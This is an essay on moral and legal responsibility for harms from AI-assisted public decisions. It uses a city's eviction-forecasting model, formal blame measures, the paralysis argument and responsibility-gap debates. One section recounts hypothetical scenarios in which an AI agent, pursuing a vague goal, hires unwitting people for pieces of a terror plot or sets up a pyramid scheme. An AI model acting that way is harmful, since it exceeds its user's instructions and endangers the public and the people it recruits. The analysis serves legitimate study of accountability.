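A plan that a model selects may not fit any of these descriptions. People who use someone else's choice as a means normally have to think of that choice first, but a search can return a plan that works through a choice nobody had in mind. Perhaps evictions fell mainly because households borrowed to pay the rent. The city could check whether the forecast depended on this by rerunning the model with loan terms and borrowing held at their old levels. If the predicted reduction in evictions dropped from 1,000 to 200, the other 800 would depend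 on changes in lending and borrowing. The plan would keep people in their homes partly by putting them into debt, though nobody had decided to do that. An official who approved the plan after seeing this result could no longer call the extra borrowing a mere side effect.

### Where incentives end and manipulation begins

Almost every policy changes what people have reason to do. A cigarette tax makes smoking more expensive, and smokers decide whether it is still worth the price. An ordinary incentive like this changes people's options but lets them judge those options for themselves, whereas manipulation interferes with their judgement, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a known weakness.

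In the English case of Field, the defendant convinced the victim that he loved him and became a beneficiary of his will. He then secretly drugged the victim for months to make him believe that he was losing his mind, and later encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping that it would kill him. The victim died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because the victim did not know that the drink was meant to kill him and so had not made an informed decision to drink it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the victim knew what he was drinking. The article links the defendant to the death through his long campaign, which had destroyed the victim's trust in his own mind and given him reasons to drink.

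Manipulation is therefore better identified by whether a plan depends on people being misinformed or judging badly than by whether its purpose is hidden. A customer might refuse to buy bread if he knew how the baker planned to spend the money, but the baker has not manipulated him. If the city announces the new date and households plan around it, the date is an ordinary change in circumstances. If a model times a loan advertisement for the hour when each household is most anxious about rent, and few people would accept the loan after comparing it with others, the plan depends on bad judgement.

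Many cases will fall between these two, because people seldom judge their options with perfect calm and full information. Pressure raises a different problem, because it can leave people little choice without deceiving them. A city could do this by stopping benefits for anyone who refused a loan.

Households that respond to an honest incentive are responsible for their choices in the ordinary way, while those who were manipulated may be fully or partly excused. A planner who offers an honest incentive can still be responsible for the outcome if they foresaw unjustified harm.

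### AI agents that hire people

Krook considers a more direct way for an AI system to work through other people. An AI agent, which can pursue a goal with little supervision, could use online platforms to hire people for parts of a crime without telling them the whole plan. One person might buy fertiliser, another rent storage space and a third buy tickets to a sporting event. Each task is legal, and none of these people would have to know they were helping to prepare a terrorist attack.

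If a human had arranged the attack, that person would be responsible for what the innocent agents did. English law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can have criminal intent, so a court would have to look to the user or the developer. A user who asked for the crime is clearly liable. But in another of Krook's scenarios, the user asks only for "lots of money" and the AI agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user does not intend a crime, the developer does not foresee it, and the people the AI agent hires may not know about it.

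A user may also ask for one crime and get a more serious one. Krook writes that the user will generally be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome. This claim relies on a 1985 decision whose rule the UK Supreme Court rejected in Jogee (2016). Foreseeing a crime can now be evidence that someone intended to assist or encourage it, but cannot replace that intention.

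Krook assesses the liability of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one, liability depends on facts such as what the party knew in ten, and Krook finds no liability in nine. This tally makes the problem look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and one party can escape liability without leaving a gap if another is liable for the same crime.

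Developers might argue that a user who gets around a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the crime. Krook would allow this defence only when the user's method was sophisticated, because otherwise a developer with weak safeguards could benefit from it. The reasoning resembles that in Dorset Yacht, since someone with a duty to guard against misuse cannot claim that easily predictable misuse was unforeseeable.

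Krook proposes making users and hired people liable without proof of fault for commonly known risks, and developers for serious risks to society as a whole. He rejects punishing AI agents themselves, partly because a user could simply start a new one.

These proposals would be hard to apply to a plan like the city's. The lenders and households responded to a public change for their own reasons, without being instructed or paid to do a task, and most of what they did was presumably legal. An agent that hires people has to send them messages and money, which investigators may be able to find, but a system that only recommends a new payment date never has to contact the people whose choices it relies on.

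## What the decision-maker knew or should have known

The official who approved the new payment date had read only the summary, which left out the model's forecast about lenders and defaults. People do not usually blame someone for a harm they did not know about, but if ignorance were always an excuse, officials could escape blame by reading as little as possible.

### What a person has to be aware of

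The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. At first sight, John is to blame only if he was aware of four things:

- what he was doing, which was starting a treadmill with someone on it
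- what made this wrong
- what it might lead to
- that he could have done something else

Philosophers disagree about what these requirements mean, and some reject one or more of them. The official knowingly moved the date and could have refused, so the difficulty is whether the official sufficiently foresaw the consequences. Some philosophers require a person to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to have believed that someone might be harmed. An official who assumed that any change affecting 100,000 households would hurt a few of them would meet only the looser requirement.

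The belief does not have to amount to knowledge. In a case by Gideon Rosen, a man called Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, and puts it in his wife's tea. It is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman believed it was arsenic but did not know, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist. His lack of knowledge does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, an official who believed the forecast about lenders could not excuse the decision afterwards by saying that nobody had tested the model on such questions.

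*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) follows the philosopher Rik Peels in distinguishing kinds of ignorance. Someone who believes a harm will not occur, or has never considered it, may have a full excuse, while someone who has considered it without reaching a conclusion has only a partial one. An official who wondered about side effects and approved the intervention anyway would therefore be more to blame than one who never thought about them. That seems unfair to the more thoughtful official, unless people can also be to blame for their ignorance.

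### Blame for being ignorant

Most philosophers think they can. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves a person unaware that something they do later is wrong. John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet without opening it. The official might have agreed, years before, to receive only summaries.

Michael Zimmerman and others have argued that such blame is rare. If John is to blame for not reading the booklet, he must have met the knowledge condition then too, so he must have been aware that it was wrong to throw it away. If he wasn't, he is to blame only if that ignorance can be traced to a still earlier act that he knew was wrong when he did it. Few cases of ignorance begin with such an act, so most people who do wrong in ignorance would be blameless.

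Few philosophers accept this result, but those who reject it disagree about where the argument fails. Some reply that a belief counts even when the person isn't thinking about it. For example, an official trained to check for side effects still believes that side effects matter while signing papers in a hurry. William FitzPatrick holds that people are to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as laziness, overconfidence or incuriosity, if others could reasonably have expected them to do better. Neil Levy objects that people who do not see these traits as vices have no reason of their own to correct them.

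Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes another view, attributionism, on which ignorance is culpable whenever it results from a lack of moral concern. On this view, the official would be to blame if he or she did not ask because he or she cared little about what happened to the households, but perhaps not if the reason was a heavy workload.

George Sher's example of Alessandra is a problem for attributionism. She leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, a crisis at the school detains her for hours, and she forgets the dog. She loves the dog and could not have predicted the crisis, yet most people would blame her. Philosophers called capacitarians explain this by saying she should have remembered the dog and was able to. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that requiring an earlier, fully conscious failure before blaming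 someone relies on too narrow an idea of control.

The official is easier to blame than Alessandra, because a person can choose to ask for a document but can't choose to remember something they have forgotten. The encyclopedia distinguishes standards for what a person should be aware of from duties of inquiry, which require a person to seek information. The official could have met a duty of inquiry with one email. Whether the official had such a duty depends partly on what there was to find and how much effort it would have taken.

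### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Several researchers have tried to define responsibility and blame precisely enough to calculate them. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with causation alone. If an act was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act.

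Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Before any one voter could change the outcome by switching sides, five others would have to switch, making the result 6 to 5. N is therefore 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of one sixth. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first case and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

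If a household defaulted only because it faced both the new date and the lenders' new terms, the city and the lenders each have a degree of 1. If the household also faced a rent increase large enough to make it default, the default would depend on the date only if the rent increase were removed, so the city's degree is one half.

The result also depends on which changes an analyst considers. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter may split the 1,000 votes evenly, the single vote could become decisive, and the second voter's degree of responsibility is one half. If the first voter must cast all 1,000 votes for one side, the single vote can never matter and the degree is zero.

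A person's degree of blame, unlike their degree of responsibility, depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the average degree of responsibility the person would have across the situations they considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

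Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the act with its alternatives instead. Blameworthiness for a harm starts from the amount by which the person believed the act would raise its probability:

δ = max(0, P(harm | act) − P(harm | alternative)).

A reader of the model's full output would have expected 4.5% of households to default with the new date and 3.0% without it, so δ for any one household is 0.045 − 0.030 = 0.015. A reader of the summary had no reason to expect any change in defaults, so δ for that reader is zero.

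The two definitions of blame can give different results for a person who read everything. If that person believed the new date would cause 2,500 defaults and prevent 1,000 others, Chockler and Halpern's blame is 0.025 per household, because it counts every default the date causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's figure is still 0.015, because it counts only the net increase.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then reduce δ if the alternative would have required a large sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, his inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. The reduced figure is δ × (K − c)/K, where c is the extra sacrifice the alternative required and K is a constant larger than any such sacrifice. The larger K is, the less the sacrifice matters.

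Suppose the city treats the 1,000 evictions that the old date would have allowed as the cost of keeping that date. A fully informed reader's blameworthiness then falls from 0.015 to about 0.011 if K is 4,000 evictions, and to 0.0075 if K is 2,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective, and anyone who chooses K implicitly makes the same judgement about defaults and evictions that nobody at the city had made.

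The figure of 0.015 looks trivial only because it concerns a single household. If the outcome were instead that more than 4,000 households default, δ would be 1, because a reader who trusted both forecasts completely would have considered this impossible under the old date and certain under the new one. Anyone who uses the measure should therefore say exactly which outcome the figure refers to.

### Beckers's objections

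Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects to this approach and to an earlier one by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. One objection concerns two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Each is certain that the other will shoot, so neither believes that holding fire would make the victim safer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure is zero for both, so nobody would be responsible for the murder.

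The same problem would arise if the city official had read the forecast but was sure that a deputy would sign if the official refused. The official's signature would then not change the probability of any default.

Braham and van Hees avoid this result by asking whether a person could have reduced the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers gives a counterexample in which two assassins can set off a bomb with separate switches. The second assassin believes there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch. He turns on his own, which raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But the bomb is wired so that if the first switch is on, leaving the second off also counts as a cause of the explosion. Turning on his switch therefore lowers the probability that he causes the explosion from 60% to 40%. He is clearly responsible, although by Braham and van Hees's test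 he did what he should have.

Beckers also rejects the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend. In one example, A loads B's gun, B decides not to fire, and C, who shoots only if B does not, kills the prisoner. Under their definition, A's loading the gun is part of the cause of death, even though nobody fired that gun. Beckers's own definition requires a chain of steps from the act to the outcome, in which each step is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the next. It also requires that at least one alternative act would not have led to the outcome along the same route.

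Beckers combines the two tests of belief. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act caused it and they believed an alternative would have made it less likely. If they believed no alternative would have done so, they are still responsible if they believed one would have left the outcome equally likely but made them less likely to be its cause. Both assassins now count as responsible, and so does an official who signs because a deputy would have signed anyway. Beckers measures the degree of responsibility by adding the two differences in probability, with the second multiplied by a weight that the user has to choose.

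For Beckers, a person can be responsible without being to blame. An official who knew about the defaults and accepted them to prevent evictions would be responsible for them, but might still have made the right choice. But an official who had read only the summary is not responsible under Beckers's definition either, because they did not believe that keeping the old date would prevent any defaults.

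Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt the measure to decisions that people and AI systems make together. In their main example, an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They ask what would have happened if the person had decided every case:

| Would the person alone have made the same mistake? | Did the system pass the case on? | Who is responsible |
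|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person |
| Yes | No | The system and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on |
| No | No | The system and whoever designed the rule |

The result in the middle row is surprising because passing the case to a person would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues defend this result by judging the system against what it should take into account, including the possible benefit of asking a person. If present AI systems are not moral agents, the designer alone carries this responsibility in practice.

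Their reviewer sees both the original data and the model's output, but the official received the decision without the warning. The procedure for writing summaries is the closest equivalent of the rule for passing cases on. If the official would have kept the old date after reading about the lenders, then under this approach whoever designed that procedure would be responsible.

### Which beliefs should count

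All these measures need a set of probabilities, which need not be the person's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The doctor had been sent literature warning of this but was too lazy to read it. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. Chockler and Halpern note that a lawyer's job in such a case is to persuade the court that a particular set of beliefs is the right one.

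There are at least three candidates for the city's case. The table gives δ for one household under each, assuming the party accepted the model's forecast.

| | Beliefs held at the time | Information available on request | What a careful person would have sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015, if checking for side effects was part of the job |
| Whoever wrote the summary | 0.015, if they read the full output | 0.015 | 0.015 |
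| The vendor of the model | 0, unless its staff saw the city's results | 0.015, if it kept logs | Depends on whether it had reason to think that summaries omit side effects |

The figures describe what each party would have expected from the new date, but only the official approved it. The writer left out the warning. If the writer believed that including it would have had a 40% chance of stopping the plan, then by the writer's estimate the omission raised each household's risk of default by 0.4 × 0.015, or 0.006. That is less than the official's figure would have been with full knowledge, but more than the official's actual figure of zero. A writer who did not expect the official to act on the warning would have an even lower figure, so this measure is more lenient on people who work for careless superiors.

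Judging people only by what they believed clears the official and the vendor, and rewards both for not finding out more. It also ignores how an organisation can shape what its staff believe. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those who had a choice. An official who is expected to sign whatever arrives may stop feeling that the contents are their concern. The city would then share the blame for the official's ignorance.

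Some legal writing supports counting information as known if it was available on request. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot claim ignorance of a risk recorded in its system's logs, just as a drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. The comparison works best if somebody at the vendor had a reason to read the logs. A drug company runs trials to learn about side effects, whereas a vendor with hundreds of clients may have promised not to look at their results.

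*Operational Agency* goes further and treats the developer as knowing the risks reflected in the training data. For a model trained on much of the internet, this would include almost every risk anyone has written about. A similar problem arises for users, who can ask a social model an unlimited number of questions. If every answer it could give counted as known to them, hardly any harm would be unforeseeable.

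The standard of a careful person avoids both extremes but requires a judgement about what care involves. The summary's writer fails it, because a reader deciding for 100,000 households would obviously want to know about 1,500 extra defaults. The official probably fails it too, because a careful official would have noticed that the summary of a plan to change when people receive money did not mention debt. The vendor fails it if earlier clients had complained about omissions or its own tests had shown them.

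A careful person would also not accept every forecast in full. Nobody knows what share of the model's warnings about side effects are false alarms, but if half were false and the other half accurate, they would have expected an increase of 0.0075 per household, half of what the model predicted.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

Even a careful person cannot foresee most consequences of an act. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, with no idea whether any act is right. Hilary Greaves discussed this problem in 2016 as "cluelessness".

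*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses an example from Greaves. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays or speeds up other people's journeys. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few milliseconds can determine which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. The drive may therefore cause a different person to be born, and everything that person does will be a further consequence of the drive.

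MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed who is born once it affects the course of 700,000 days in people's lives. Moving the payment date for 100,000 households would affect 36.5 million household-days in a year. They also cite US figures that the average motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in 100 will be involved in a fatal accident. If an act eventually replaces 100 future motorists with 100 different ones, it can be expected to cause about one fatal accident and prevent about one.

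Greaves finds some kinds of cluelessness more troubling than others. If there is no reason to expect the remote effects of one option to be better than those of another, they cancel out in expectation. Cases are harder when there is evidence on both sides and no obvious way to weigh it. The new date was one of these harder cases before the city consulted its model, because it might have reduced borrowing by households short of rent money or encouraged lenders to sell them more loans.

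### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that remote effects are an even greater problem for people who reject consequentialism. Many of these people believe that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit. The argument runs as follows:

1. Almost anything a person does will cause many serious harms and benefits that nobody can foresee.
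2. There is no more reason to expect benefits than harms.
3. The reasons against causing the harms are stronger than the reasons in favour of causing the benefits.
4. These effects far outnumber the foreseeable ones, so they decide what a person should do.
5. A person should therefore do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare ordinary life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever rolls them gains a dollar, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone, with about equal chances. If causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life, a roll has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2, or −½, and a dollar does not make up for that. Driving to buy milk is a similar gamble involving many more lives, so the argument implies that people should stay at home. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to cast doubt on the beliefs that lead to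 it.

Lenman holds that effects which even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee are normally not a moral concern. MacAskill and Mogensen ask where to draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects. Suppose people may ignore any effect with a probability below some threshold. Someone is about to press a button whose chance of killing one person is just below the threshold, and then learns that it would kill a million people with the same probability. That person obviously has to think again. The attention a possible harm deserves therefore depends on its size as well as its probability.

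Another reply is that most of the harms result from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator will do the killing and would otherwise buy from a competitor. This is a good answer where the harm is predictable, as in the city's case, where the model could predict it, but it is less convincing for a driver who has no idea what anyone will later do.

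Some philosophers count an act as doing harm only if every link between the act and the harm is of the right kind, and a long chain might well contain one of the wrong kind. MacAskill and Mogensen describe a box with a button on top and millions of unknown mechanisms inside. Anyone who presses the button knowing that a person in the front row will die has killed that person, whatever happens inside the box.

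A more promising reply is that the drive is not a bad prospect for anyone, since each person is as likely to benefit from its remote effects as to suffer from them. Few people object to a vaccine that kills one child in a million but saves 50, because every child is safer with it. MacAskill and Mogensen are not persuaded, partly because many of the people affected would never have existed without the drive, so it is unclear what it would mean for the drive to make them better or worse off.

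The formal measures of blame differ on the same point. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, the driver's blameworthiness for any particular future death is zero, because the driver has no reason to think the drive makes that death more likely. Under Chockler and Halpern's, it is above zero, because their measure counts the chance of causing a death and does not subtract the chance of preventing one. This difference shows that the paralysis argument depends on counting harms without letting benefits fully offset them. It does not refute the argument, because someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will reject a measure that ignores that distinction.

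The published version of *The Paralysis Argument* summarises MacAskill and Mogensen's solution as accepting a highly demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. People who think it normally wrong to kill one person to save a few others may accept it when the benefit is large enough, and *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of killing one person to save billions. If a person can do enough expected good by trying to improve the distant future, this could outweigh the unforeseeable harms. But an ordinary trip for milk would then need to serve that purpose too. Readers who find this as hard to believe as paralysis have a reason to prefer the reply that nobody's prospects are worse.

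### Whether there is a duty to ask the model

That reply depends on ignorance, which a credible forecast removes for the effects it covers. If a model predicts that households without a loan are likely to start borrowing and default, those households are no longer as likely to gain from the new date as to lose. Anyone who reads the forecast and approves the date has knowingly raised the households' risk. Responsibility does grow with the ability to predict, but only for effects that the model can predict. A driver, for example, is unlikely to have a forecast of which future accidents a trip to the supermarket will cause.

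Decision-makers who could have asked the model but didn't are harder to judge. Legal scholars have proposed extending what counts as foreseeable. According to *Operational Agency*, Andrew Selbst would include what an algorithm can predict, and Karni Chagal-Feferkorn would treat a user as having the algorithm's capacity to process information. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests that courts might find a firm wilfully ignorant if it avoided a cheap, fast query that would have provided the information it needed.

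The effort of asking matters, but so does the chance that the answer would change the decision. Suppose a default is 0.8 times as bad as an eviction. The new date then does net harm equivalent to 200 evictions (1,000 − 0.8 × 1,500 = −200). If the official thought there was a 5% chance that the full output would reveal a problem of this size, and would have kept the old date in that case, the expected benefit of reading it was equivalent to preventing 10 evictions, which is easily worth an afternoon.

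If a default is half as bad as an eviction, the new date still has a net benefit equal to preventing 250 evictions. An informed official could reasonably have approved it, so the failure to read the output may not have changed the number of defaults. The official would still have neglected a duty to ask, and might have missed a chance to warn households about the loans.

An official's duty to ask questions must have a limit, because each further question is less likely to change the decision and some of the answers will be false alarms. The official also has to ask about the alternatives, because a model that lists only the people harmed by each proposed change will make every change look wrong, even one that prevents evictions.

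## Whether anyone is left responsible

The duty to ask questions has a limit, so everyone involved in a decision can do what their role requires and serious harm may still follow. In the city's case, somebody left out a warning and the official did not ask for it. Suppose instead that the model had failed to predict the lenders' response, the official had read every page, and no reasonable test would have revealed the error. The households that defaulted might still feel that someone must be responsible, though it is hard to say who. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems create such responsibility gaps and whether they would matter.

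### Matthias's argument

The debate began with Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet this condition.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
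4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias does not state the third premise, but the conclusion needs it.

Matthias supports the first claim with examples of ordinary products. A manual describes what a device will do, which gives users control over it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. No manual can list what a learning machine will do, because that depends on what it encounters after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this one.

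The manufacturer may well have known, however, that such lifts occasionally strand somebody. Matthias answers that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error and so does not help settle who is responsible. This is the weakest point in his argument, because people are often to blame for risks they knew only as statistics. A factory owner who knows that an unguarded machine injures about one worker in 100 each year cannot excuse an injury by saying he did not know who would be hurt. If the lift's manufacturer is not to blame, the better explanation is that the risk was small and worth taking. Matthias himself allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

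Most philosophers accept the third premise, but *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating some AI agents as answerable. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which helps when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds without deciding whether the agent is conscious. This might suit an agent that earns its own server costs and keeps running after its owner dies. But selling a ship does not imply that the ship deserved blame, so the proposal offers a source of compensation without challenging the premise about moral responsibility. It also does not suit the city's model, which has no funds to seize and whose owner is easy to find.

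### When the system only recommends

The first and third premises apply equally to a system that only gives advice, but the second is weaker when a person has to approve the choice. A recommended payment date has no effect until someone acts on it, so an official who is free to refuse has a kind of control that the lift's owner lacks.

Matthias considers a similar safeguard for a system that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert would check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because the system is meant for places that have no expert. That reason holds for a remote clinic but not for a city hall, where officials have time to examine a plan before they approve it.

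Approval does less to restore foresight. Matthias points out that people cannot properly supervise a machine that has more information than they do, such as a car's navigation computer. The official could reject the new date but could not redo a forecast for 100,000 households. They could still ask how accurate the model's earlier forecasts had been and what would happen if this one were wrong. Someone who approves a plan they cannot check knowingly takes a risk, and is to blame if the stakes were too high to justify it.

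Sometimes the approval is only nominal. An official who has to clear 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each and cannot be expected to find a hidden side effect. Whoever set that workload could have foreseen such mistakes, so part of the responsibility moves to them. The city would come closest to Matthias's lift if the system changed payment dates automatically every month and learned from the results, though somebody would still have decided to let it do so.

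None of this explains the failure in the original example, where the model predicted the extra defaults but a summary left out the warning. Summaries were leaving out warnings long before machine learning existed.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Sometimes nobody can find out who did what, and sometimes everyone's part is known but each person has a reasonable excuse.

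Suppose a city department head limited summaries to one page because officials had complained about long ones. An analyst filled the page with results about evictions, since that was the stated objective, and assumed someone else was checking for side effects. The lawyers checked only whether the plan was legal. The official assumed any of these people would have mentioned a serious problem. Each of them could have done a little better, but none did anything that seems bad enough to account for 1,500 extra defaults.

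One response is to blame the city as a whole. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members. If so, it is hard to see how the city could be to blame if none of its members were. Other philosophers avoid this difficulty by holding that an organisation can be at fault in its own right. But if the city then has to pay a penalty, the money comes from its residents, including the households that defaulted.

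Thompson thought that individuals in such organisations can still be responsible. In this version of the case, the most promising candidate is the department head, who divided up the work without assigning anyone to look for side effects. That failing is different from causing the defaults and less serious, but a particular person could have avoided it.

### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people who speak of "the" responsibility gap treat at least four problems as one. Matthias was concerned with culpability, but AI can also make it harder for people to explain themselves to each other, for officials to explain themselves to the public, and for anyone to recognise and carry out their duties beforehand. The payment-date example contains only some of these gaps.

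| Gap | What is missing | In the original payment-date example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Probably no gap, since the summary's writer left out an obvious warning and the official could have asked for the full output |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | A partial gap, since the official can say why he or she approved the date but perhaps not how the model arrived at its forecast |
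| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain a decision to a forum such as a council | A gap if a private contractor designed the summary and the council can question only the official |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | A clear gap, since nobody at the city had considered how to weigh defaults against evictions |

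The gap in public accountability arises because automation changes who makes the important choices. Case workers who met citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Digital systems have moved much of it to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and are rarely seen by the public at work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. In the city, whoever designed the summary decided what the official would know, but a council inquiry might never identify them.

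Active responsibility can fail in two ways. An analyst may believe that she isn't responsible for side effects, or she may know that she is but lack the training, time or confidence to resist pressure from a superior. Clearer instructions would help in the first case but probably not in the second. Either failure can also lead to the other gaps, because people who never had a clear duty have a better excuse later.

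### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues in a 2021 article that responsibility is a flexible practice that includes demanding an explanation and correcting behaviour as well as blaming. If nobody deserves blame for the stranded executive, the lift's manufacturer can still explain what happened and fix the fault. This is true, but it shows only that other forms of responsibility remain when nobody is culpable. A household that believes somebody wronged it may not be satisfied with a promise to improve the model.

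Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who worry about such gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons why they would be bad. People who can avoid blame have less reason to prevent harm, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and anger without a proper target may fall on a scapegoat. No-fault fines and insurance could address much of the first two problems. But these measures would not establish whether anyone had wronged the victims, so a gap would still be a loss to people who care about that.

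Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI systems with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its use reduced the total risk, kept the risk to each person as low as possible, and met the strictest technically feasible safety standard. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes the point in dispute. Engineers have established what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has yet done so for AI. The city would also find it difficult to keep the risk to each person as low as possible, because a new payment date might reduce the total harm and still leave households without loans worse off.

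John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and whoever makes such a choice has to live with it. Leaving it to a machine could spare people that burden. An official who has to choose between 1,000 evictions and 1,500 defaults might be glad of the relief. But somebody still has to weigh defaults against evictions or decide to let the machine do it, and an official who does either has made the tragic choice in a less visible form. The relief also doesn't help the households, who lose a person who would have had to answer to them.

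### From blame to control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) think the debate should be about control. In their view, there is no responsibility gap, because a harm that a machine causes is either blameless, in which case no blame is missing, or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. They think people should worry instead about a "control gap", in which a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because it is not as well controlled as it should be.

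This is convincing for harms that were just bad luck. It is less convincing for the version with the department head, the analyst and the lawyers, where people were at fault but the blame each deserves seems small compared with the harm. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can reply that small faults sometimes have terrible results, as when a driver looks away for a second. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective, and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

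Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also want designers to concentrate on control, and they recommend an approach called meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain its two conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. First, a system must track the relevant people's reasons, which means that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Second, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

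The city's model fails the first condition. Its objective gave defaults a weight of zero, so it would have recommended the same date even if the officials had cared twice as much about debt. The official's power to refuse does not fix this, because an official who does not know about the defaults has no reason to refuse. A self-driving car can fail in a similar way if it responds correctly to every pedestrian and junction but not to its driver's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

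### Accepting responsibility without fault

Better control reduces the number of harms for which nobody seems responsible, but some will still occur. Several philosophers argue that people can be responsible for these harms without being to blame.

Trystan Goetze (2022) thinks that computing professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do because they are bound up with those systems, a relation he calls moral entanglement. Similarly, parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may owe the neighbour an apology and a new window, even if they supervised the child well. But the vendor's developers, the city's analysts and the official are all entangled with the payment date to some degree, so the idea needs a further rule about who owes the households what.

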